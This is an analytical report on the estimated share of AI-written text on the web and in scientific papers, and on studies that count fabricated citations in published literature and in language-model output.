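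If synthetic text itself makes models worse, even the accurate surveys should gradually reduce accuracy on rare facts. If keeping the real text is enough to prevent this, accuracy should remain stable over many generations. If false but fluent text is the main danger, the accurate surveys should do little harm, while the faulty ones should teach the model the wrong figures with almost no change in test loss. More than one of these could be true.

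The researchers would also need to vary how many pages repeat each wrong figure, from one to several thousand, and how many give the right one. This would show how many false pages it takes to change a model's answer when true pages are present. None of the experiments above measured this in a corpus that resembles a real crawl.

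## How much of the web and of technical writing is AI-written

Estimates of how much text language models now write or edit range from a tenth of English web pages to nine in ten biomedical papers. Much of the difference arises because some studies count all pages and others only new ones, and because some include text that a model only polished. Every estimate also depends on a detection method that makes mistakes.

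### How detectors err and how to correct for it

A detector produces a false positive when it labels human text as AI-written, and a false negative when it labels AI-written text as human. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. Anyone who knows both rates can turn the share of flagged texts into an estimate of the true share p, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

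p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% flags 220 of 1,000 pages. The estimated AI-written share is (0.22 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 25%. If a model wrote 247 of the pages, the detector would correctly flag about 197 of them and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 753, or 220 in total.

The two errors nearly cancel out here, but false positives matter much more when AI text is rare. *DeGenTWeb*, a study of machine-written websites, gives an example (He and Govindan, 2026). If a model wrote most of the text on 5% of sites and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in six flagged sites is a false positive, even if the detector misses nothing.

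The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, and these vary with the text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues tested Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram. It caught between 66% and 100% of the English texts that a model had written or edited, depending on the test collection. With that range of sensitivities, the true share in the made-up example could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

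False alarms varied even more. The researchers set the detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written English texts in a test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI-written text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. If a study reports only the share of flagged pages, its figure includes these false alarms.

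### Web pages

Visokay and colleagues then estimated the share of AI text across the web by running Open Pangram on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the pages with English text. They used a statistical model to correct for false positives and false negatives, with separate error rates for different kinds of page, and to weight the results to match the whole archive. By their estimate, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026.

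"AI-edited" includes text that a person wrote and a model revised, so 24% is not the share of pages that a model wrote from scratch. It is unclear how much editing a page needs before it counts. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with a model, but the model had produced 77% of the tokens in the median text. It might well not flag a page on which a model only corrected the grammar.

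The share of pages that are AI-written depends heavily on the kind of site. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many others link to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. The share was 11.6% on the highest-ranked sites, such as WordPress and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the lowest-ranked, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses, so university course notes are less likely to be AI-written than pages on a company's site.

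The reported 95% range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. In the fitted model, Binoculars told AI-written web pages from human ones hardly better than chance, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. The 17% figure for pages with no English relies on a test in which Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI-written text, so each flagged page counts as nearly three in the estimate. If Open Pangram catches a larger share on real pages, 17% is too high.

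### Why the estimates for the web differ

Estimates from other studies range from 10% to 50%. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, but covered only English pages and did not correct for the detector's errors. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026, and in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

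*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University, covers only new pages. It sampled English pages that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. Among new pages from the end of that period, a commercial version of Pangram classed about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

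The highest figure comes from a marketing agency, Graphite. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and counts an article only if most of its text appears to be AI-written. The share was 49.9% for articles published in early 2026, averaged across three detectors. Graphite tested the detectors on articles from before ChatGPT and on new ones it generated with three recent models. Each detector had average error rates below 2%, but Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

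| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | Mid-2025 | 35% |
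| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English websites, mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | 21% |

The estimates seem to conflict mostly because some measure the AI-written share of all web pages and others measure the share of new pages. Many pages are older than ChatGPT, so the share of all pages is lower. Pew Research Center's figures of 10% for all English pages and 35% for those published after ChatGPT's release are consistent if about 29% of English pages appeared after the release and almost none of the older ones are AI-written, since 35% of 29% is about 10%. This is only a rough check, because Pew found a publication date on just 10% to 15% of pages, and those are not a random selection.

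Articles are also only one kind of page. Companies publish many of them to attract visitors from search engines, and a model can write one for far less than the hundreds of dollars that Graphite says a human writer may charge. One would therefore expect a higher AI share among new articles than among new pages in general. The study by He and Govindan counts whole websites, so a site with 20 pages has the same weight in the results as one with 20,000.

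Different denominators also help explain why some figures are still rising and others are not. Graphite's share has stayed near 50% since early 2025, which Axios, in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), took as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened. But if half of all new articles are AI-written, the AI share of the whole web keeps growing as they accumulate. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. A steady AI share of new articles does not fully explain that acceleration. Nearly four fifths of the growth since 2021 came from sites with fewer inbound links, so perhaps small businesses now use AI for pages that Graphite would not class as articles.

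Two estimates still disagree, though both used the same detector, Open Pangram, on English pages from the same archive, a month apart. Pew found that 10% of pages were AI-written, while Visokay and colleagues found 33%. Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors raises it only to 14%. That correction assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, about the share of Pew's pre-ChatGPT pages that the detector flagged, and a sensitivity of 66%, the lowest in the tests on English.

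Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, which removed 42% of the archive. If Pew's sample contained the same proportion of such pages and none of them were AI-written, the share among the rest would be about 24%, well short of 33%. The two teams also used different cut-offs, and Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other repeated material, whereas Pew used a file with only code and media removed. Neither study shows how much these differences affect the results. A commercial Pangram model gave similar overall shares on 62,370 of Pew's pages, which lends Pew's result some support. For now, the AI share of English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

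### Surveys and other computer science papers

In October 2025, arXiv began requiring computer science surveys and position papers to be accepted by a journal or conference before submission. It said that language models were writing more of them, but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested the claim in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They had a language model classify papers as reviews (including surveys and position papers) or non-reviews, using only titles and abstracts. They then ran Pangram's commercial detector on the abstracts of 100 computer science papers from each month. In 2025, it flagged 43.3% of the reviews and 23.3% of the other papers.

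Elazar and Antoniak's other detection method estimates the AI share of a whole group of papers from the adjectives they use. On papers from 2020 to 2022, it put the AI share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers, although ChatGPT did not appear until the end of that period. When writing reviews, people apparently use more of the adjectives that the method associates with AI. After a separate correction for each group, the 2025 estimates were 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. Without the correction, part of the gap would have come from how people write reviews.

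An AI-written abstract does not prove that a model wrote the rest of the paper. Elazar and Antoniak obtained the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, and Pangram flagged the full text of 51% of the reviews and 59% of the others. On this stricter measure, the 2025 shares fall to 26% for reviews and 16% for other papers. Reviews may well have a higher AI share, but the 2025 sample probably included only about 100 of them, so by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from one to 19 percentage points.

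*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) cites a study of abstracts which found that, in most fields, words typical of AI were more common in reviews than in other papers. They were also more common in narrative reviews than in systematic reviews and meta-analyses, where it is easier to check how the author chose the sources.

The totals look different from the shares because arXiv receives far more papers that are not reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers posted by computer scientists in 2025 had AI-generated abstracts. They conclude that a rule against reviews does little to reduce moderators' work. Such a rule also affects some fields more than others, since reviews make up 49% of papers on computers and society but only 2% of those on computer vision. For a newcomer who wants an overview of a topic, however,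 the share among reviews matters more than the total number of AI-written papers.

None of these studies counts technical tutorials or blog posts separately. The closest evidence comes from He and Govindan, who searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 articles from wikiHow, a site of practical instructions, between February and August 2025. A model had written most of the text on 13.6% of the sites they could classify. About two thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results.

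These figures are probably too low, because the free detector that He and Govindan used misses text from the newest models. False alarms should have little effect, since He and Govindan judged each site on 15 pages and wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites from 2014. A separate study by Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Both findings could be true, because He and Govindan count a search if even one of its 20 results is from an AI-written site. The two studies also used different search engines.

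### Biomedical papers

The highest estimate is for biomedical research. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They conclude that 77% of the 2025 papers, and 89% of those from December 2025, show signs that a model wrote or edited some of the text.

Researchers looked for 379 words, such as "delves", "potential" and "these", that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release. They extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to predict what share of abstracts would contain it if nobody used AI. For December 2025, they predicted that 33% of abstracts would contain "these", but 50% did.

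A word like this works as a crude detector. It "flags" 50% of abstracts and has a false-positive rate of 33%. Nobody knows its sensitivity, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word, but this cannot exceed 100%. Putting 100% into the correction formula gives the lowest possible AI share:

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

The researchers then searched for larger sets of words, and counted a paper if it contained any word in the set. With a large enough set, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so the minimum comes close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

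Earlier figures were much lower because they were minimums. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024 were written with LLM assistance. The new method gives 31% for abstracts from that year and 52% for full papers. Gray also used excess vocabulary and found signs of AI in over 10% of scholarly articles from 2024, all fields combined.

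A stricter measure gives a far smaller number for 2025. Richard She, a biologist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, ran the detector Pangram on the main text of 5,077 papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, he reports that Pangram classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the papers, and that only six papers appeared to be AI-written throughout. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021.

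The two studies measure different things. Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if a model left traces anywhere in it, even just by changing some of the wording. In the study by She, a paper counts only if the detector classes a whole stretch of several hundred words as AI-written. The journals also differ, since She found very few AI-written passages in the most selective ones, such as *Nature* and *Cell*.

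Holzwarth and colleagues may also have counted some papers written without a model, because authors who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its vocabulary. She's study may have missed AI drafts that authors rewrote thoroughly. Together, the results suggest that most biomedical authors now use a model somewhere in their writing, but that few publish papers written entirely by one, at least in prominent journals.

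### AI-written does not mean wrong

Much of this use seems to be for help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the 2025 share at 37% in countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% elsewhere. Using a model to correct grammar is unlikely to introduce a made-up finding, though it may change the meaning of a sentence.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as its share of AI-written text grew. GPT-4o-mini picked up to five checkable claims from each sampled page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of refuted claims. In the same project, about three quarters of the Americans surveyed said they were coming across more false information as AI content spread.

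The result is weak evidence that AI text is accurate. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* notes that the fact-checkers covered only about 250 pages. Spread over 33 months, that is about eight pages, or at most 40 claims, per month. If 5% of claims were false, the checkers would find about two a month, so even a large increase could be hard to tell from chance. They also counted a claim as an error only if evidence contradicted it, not if they found no evidence either way, although unsourced claims are a typical fault of AI-written text. Dolezal told the news site 404 Media that AI might be adding more of these unverifiable claims.

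The study did find that AI text is more uniform in meaning, though not significantly more uniform in style. The researchers compared random pairs of pages using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Pairs of AI-written or AI-assisted pages were on average 33% more similar than pairs of human-written ones. Both averages were low (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction), as one would expect for pages on unrelated subjects. If AI-written pages on one topic also tend to make the same claims, a reader or a model will be less able to rely on other pages to correct their mistakes, but the study did not test that.

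Prevalence matters more directly for the argument about model collapse, which applies even if the AI-written text is accurate. In Wang's experiment with GPT-2, the smallest synthetic share was 25%, and it raised perplexity by about 3% after seven rounds. The estimate for all web pages, 24%, is close to that share, but the comparison is loose because some of the 24% is human writing that a model edited, and a training corpus does not contain the same mixture of pages as the web.

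Measuring how much technical writing is AI-assisted is only a first step toward judging its accuracy. These studies can count a survey as AI-assisted whether its author read every cited paper and had a model correct the English, or read none of them and had a model write the whole survey. Telling these surveys apart requires checking their claims and references, and the simplest check is whether the cited papers exist.

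## How many cited papers do not exist

Several teams have counted nonexistent references in large collections of papers, and their results differ even more than the estimates of AI-written text. For biomedical papers, one team estimated about one nonexistent reference in 370 for August 2025, while another counted about one in 8,000 for the end of that year. Tests of the models themselves give much higher rates. In one test without web search, models released in 2026 invented a reference in about a third of their answers.

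### The rise since ChatGPT

The largest study is the audit of 111 million references by Zhao and colleagues, which covers 2.5 million papers and runs to August 2025. They looked up every cited title and tracked the share that had no match. Because some real works also fail to match, they treat the fairly steady share from before late 2022 as the normal error rate and count only the rise above it:

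share of nonexistent references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If, hypothetically, 1.5% of titles had no match in 2022 and 1.9% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%. The team estimated the rise separately for four collections.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated nonexistent share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
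| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central is an archive of biomedical journal articles, most of them peer-reviewed. The team used a random 10% of its recent papers and seems to have scaled the count up to the whole archive, since an average month of the sample contains about 280,000 references, and 0.27% of that is only about 760. SSRN's high rate looks less reliable than the others, because 767 is 1.91% of only about 40,000 references, which would come from several hundred papers.

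Zhao and colleagues estimate that 2025 papers in these four collections contain 146,932 nonexistent references, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central.

The method depends on the normal error rate staying the same after 2022. If authors began to cite more blog posts, model documentation or very new preprints, the method would fail to match more real works and count them as fake. The team used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, but such a filter will miss some. Patterns across fields and papers are good evidence for the team's view that language models are behind much of the rise. Estimated rates are highest in the social sciences and computer science, and arXiv subfields with more AI-assisted abstracts tend to have more nonexistent references (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be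 a perfect match). The same relationship holds across individual papers. This doesn't rule out other causes, since people who study AI probably both use it more and cite more material that the databases lack.

Most of the rise came from papers with a few fake references each. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points in PubMed Central, and 7.4 and 2.0 points on SSRN, which had more of the extreme cases. A nonexistent reference will therefore usually appear in a list that is otherwise mostly real.

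### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with other papers from the same field and time, adjusting for the share of unmatched references that were probably ordinary errors. Last authors had published less by 2022 if their papers had nonexistent references: 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Nonexistent references were also more common in papers written by one person or a small team. Newer researchers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a cited paper does not exist.

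By 2025, these authors had largely caught up with the comparison group in output. Relative to that group, their output had roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. The researchers see this as a sign that language models now help careless or inexperienced authors publish a great deal. Some of the increase may just reflect normal career progress, though, because many people who had published little by 2022 were just starting out.

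A nonexistent reference can still credit a real person. On arXiv, names in such references were 22% less likely than names in real references to match anyone's publication record. The researchers whose names did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. A model completing a plausible author list tends to produce names that occur often in its training text.

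The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, which suggests that models proposed some of those too. Naser found a similar preference in references written by ten models. The real papers they cited had median citation counts of roughly 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. This seems to conflict with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that AI adopters cite slightly less-cited work, but they counted as an adopter anyone whose abstract showed signs of AI help, and many of those authors may have used a model only for their English.

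### How many get past moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators do not check reference lists systematically, but they do reject papers for other faults. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that 2.2% of the references in them did not exist by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Because moderators accept most submissions, an estimated 78.8% of all nonexistent references still got through.

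Journals removed even fewer nonexistent references. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. This figure may be somewhat too high if it includes real works missing from the databases, since editors would have no reason to remove those. A journal's impact is only a rough guide to its rate of nonexistent references. Rates were markedly higher in the tenth of journals with the lowest impact and markedly lower in the top tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear pattern.

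Zhao and colleagues also found that Google Scholar entries that other papers cite but that lead to no real publication have become much more common since 2024. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that Google Scholar listed and at least two papers cited. An author can therefore pick up a nonexistent reference from a search engine without using a language model.

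### A count of individual cases

Maxim Topaz and four colleagues took a different approach in *Fabricated citations*, a research letter that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. They looked for individual nonexistent references in 2,471,758 papers from the openly licensed part of PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describe the method:

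1. The program took every reference that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. This covered 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references.
2. It retrieved the paper with that number and compared it with the title and other details in the reference.
3. If they did not match, further filters removed harmless differences, such as shortened titles.
4. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. If the cited work did exist, the program recorded only a wrong identifier.

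The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and early February 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The program's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the references may be real works, but a constant error of that size would not explain a twelvefold rise.

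The team checked 30 references in a cancer journal's paper on urinary surgery and found that 18 were fake. The fakes fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Another 15 fakes came from 11 papers that shared the same two core co-authors and appeared in one surgical journal. That pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to people who need publications. The audit cannot show how many of the fakes came from paper mills, deliberate fraud or careless use of AI.

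The rate of fabrication was 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers. These figures seem to count papers with at least one fabricated reference, since the average for all papers was 11.4 such papers per 10,000. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, which gives them more chances to include a fake, so the share of references that are fabricated may be no higher in reviews than in other papers. But someone who relies on a review is more likely to be relying on a paper that contains a fabricated reference.

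According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake citations at the time of the audit. Many of these papers had been out for only a few months. Some of the fake citations had already spread to other papers, including systematic reviews that inform medical care.

Both teams date the steepest part of the rise from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, but this cannot fully explain the delay, because arXiv shows the same delay even though preprints appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with tools that search the web and assemble references automatically. Many authors may also have used models first to polish their English and only later to find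 sources.

### Why the two results differ so much

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 nonexistent references in a single month, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in just over three years. The two collections contain similar numbers of papers per month, so size does not explain the difference. Papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so if 0.27% of references do not exist, there are roughly 1,390 nonexistent references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate Topaz's team found in late 2025, which was 51.3 per 10,000 papers.

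The most likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so the program could catch a fake only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Models do produce such mismatches. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment with GPT-4o, 33 fabricated references came with a DOI, a permanent code for a publication, and 21 of these codes led to unrelated articles while 12 led nowhere. A fake whose code leads nowhere, or that has no code, may well be among the 28.5 million references that Topaz's team did not check. For both results to be right, just over 1% of the unchecked references from late 2025 would have to be fake. That seems possible, but nobody has tested it.

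Zhao's estimate could also be too high. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how inaccurate an automatic check can be. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys about language models led to no existing work. In November, İlter withdrew that figure and corrected it to 0.14%, or 13 fake references out of 9,012.

The first version had extracted the references from PDF files, which often ran an identifier together with the words after it and made a genuine identifier look invented. None of the 939 citations that İlter had called phantoms was fake. Of these, 652 were real works that a better program could find, and 208 matched no reference at all and were probably pieces of tables or captions. The original program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the surveys, which contained nine of the 13 citations that were fake.

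Zhao's method is much less vulnerable to this problem because it subtracts any error that stays constant over time. Even so, İlter's 0.14% is well below Zhao's 0.39% for arXiv as a whole, although surveys about language models come from a field that uses AI heavily. At Zhao's rate, İlter would have found about 35 fakes instead of 13. The comparison is weak because 11 of the 13 were in two surveys, and a different 50 surveys might have given a very different total.

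| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz's team |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | The rise in the share of cited titles without a match | Titles missing from four databases whose identifier belongs to another paper |
| What they miss | Real titles with invented authors; fake titles that several papers already cite; fields whose references omit titles | Real titles with invented authors; any fake without a PubMed identifier |
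| What they may wrongly include | Real works that the databases lack, if authors now cite more of them | Real works that have a wrong identifier and are missing from all four databases |

Topaz's count is best read as a minimum because nobody knows what share of the fakes the program caught. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative. It does leave out references that combine a real title with invented details, but any increase in citations of unindexed works would inflate it. The true number for biomedical papers is probably much closer to Zhao's estimate than to Topaz's count, though the evidence for this is indirect.

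Faults that neither team counts may be common. Nine of İlter's 13 fakes combined parts of real publications; İlter calls these chimeric references. One gave the correct arXiv number of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Someone who checked only the number would have accepted the reference as real. The ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

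### Computer science conferences

Sakai and colleagues checked all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. A program extracted 741,656 references, kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and flagged 4,104 that it could not match. The researchers then checked by hand the 2,950 papers that contained the flagged references. They stopped checking a paper once they found one nonexistent reference, so they counted papers rather than references.

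The researchers found 295 papers that cited at least one paper that does not exist. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, had 154, or 3.7% of its papers. Most of those were in the main programme or its companion volume, both fully peer reviewed. Topics that had only recently become separate areas of the conference, such as AI agents, had some of the highest rates. The researchers suspect that such areas have trouble finding qualified reviewers.

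Only a tenth of the papers the program flagged contained a nonexistent reference. The share was about 5% among papers with one flagged reference and 77% among those with four or more. Treating every unmatched title as a fake would have overstated the number of affected papers tenfold.

The 2.59% is about 12 times the share of papers that Topaz's team found for 2025, but the definitions differ. Sakai and colleagues also counted references that resembled a real paper but had at least two main details wrong, such as the authors and the venue. But they left out references to journals and books, so they too describe their total as a minimum.

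Other computing conferences show a similar rise. *Testing Our Foundations* reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers on computing education, all from the most recent part of its data. At the largest conference affected, the number went from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) notes that ACL found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers when it checked the final versions for its 2026 conference. Sakai and colleagues found 86 such papers at ACL 2025, even with workshops included, though ACL's own search may have been more thorough.

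None of these studies covers tutorials or blog posts. Zhao and colleagues expect higher rates where nobody reviews the text or keeps an index of sources. That is a reasonable guess, but no one has tested it.

### What models produce from memory

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references, which counts of published papers cannot show. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full. The models came from eight developers, dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. The team searched four databases for every title the models gave and checked possible matches by hand.

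Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without one, and in 1.7% the model declined to answer. Only 14.9% gave the correct title, identifier, journal, year and authors. Most of the errors were in the author lists. Among references to real papers with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the author list 52% of the time. When the author list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and made up the others.

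The averages hide large differences between models:

- Mistral's small Ministral 3B invented 98.4% of its references and never gave a real one with a working identifier.
- DeepSeek-R1 invented 33.6%, less than most of the commercial models.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented 13.0%. It named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its answers but got every detail right in only 19.9%.
- Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers about as often (77.6%) and got every detail right in 54.6%, the best result in the test.
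- Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references.

The test was probably harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a known fake from a published paper, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the sentence. The team also used these passages to check whether models repeat fakes already in print, and found that they rarely did. The titles the models invented had little in common with the published fakes, and the identifiers almost never matched. The models were apparently making up new references rather than recalling false ones from their training text.

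In a March 2026 audit, Naser asked ten models, also without search, for references on topics in four fields, and scored each of the 69,557 references from 0 to 100 by how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record. The main results count any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. A looser cut-off of 65 gives much lower rates.

| Model | Hallucinated, strict cut-off | Hallucinated, looser cut-off |
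|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

With a looser cut-off, the rate for all ten models together falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. The looser cut-off probably gives a figure closer to the share of references that don't exist. Another model searched the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real, so the strict cut-off counts many real papers with wrong details as hallucinated.

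Under the strict cut-off, the rate was 26.6% for AI and language processing but 50.1% for structural engineering, which has less of its literature freely available online. Every model also did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references (74.1% on average) than for "seminal and foundational" ones (55.0%). Both averages are above the overall rate, presumably because they cover only some of the prompts. Someone who wants a guide to a new technique will usually need recent papers, which models are most likely to get wrong.

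Models also seldom invented the same reference, although those that learn from the same literature can recall the same real paper. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models produced.

### What models produce with search

Search lowers the rate, though the available tests measure something slightly different. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checks web addresses instead of titles. It collected the addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions and tried to open each one. It counted an address as invented if the page did not load and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it.

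| System | Addresses checked | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% |

A deep research system runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, much like a survey. Google's system cited about 113 addresses per question and had the highest error rate, so a long list of sources is not evidence of reliability. OpenAI's system cited 41 and invented far fewer. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's system may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not check this.

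These rates are not directly comparable with those for titles, because a model may give a wrong address for a real paper, or a working address for a page that does not support the claim. The archive also lacks copies of some real pages, which would make the rates too high. No test in this group gave the same models the same request with and without search, so the size of the improvement from search is uncertain. All ten systems are several generations old.

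### Whether newer models do better

Models have improved on average since ChatGPT appeared, but not steadily. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) lists six early studies in which 51% of 732 citations were fabricated, with rates from 17% to 94%. According to Naser, Walters and Wilder's own test found rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. In the 2025 experiment with GPT-4o, the rate was 19.9%, but it varied by topic, from 6% for depression to 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which is less familiar. Part of any apparent progress may therefore come from the choice of questions.

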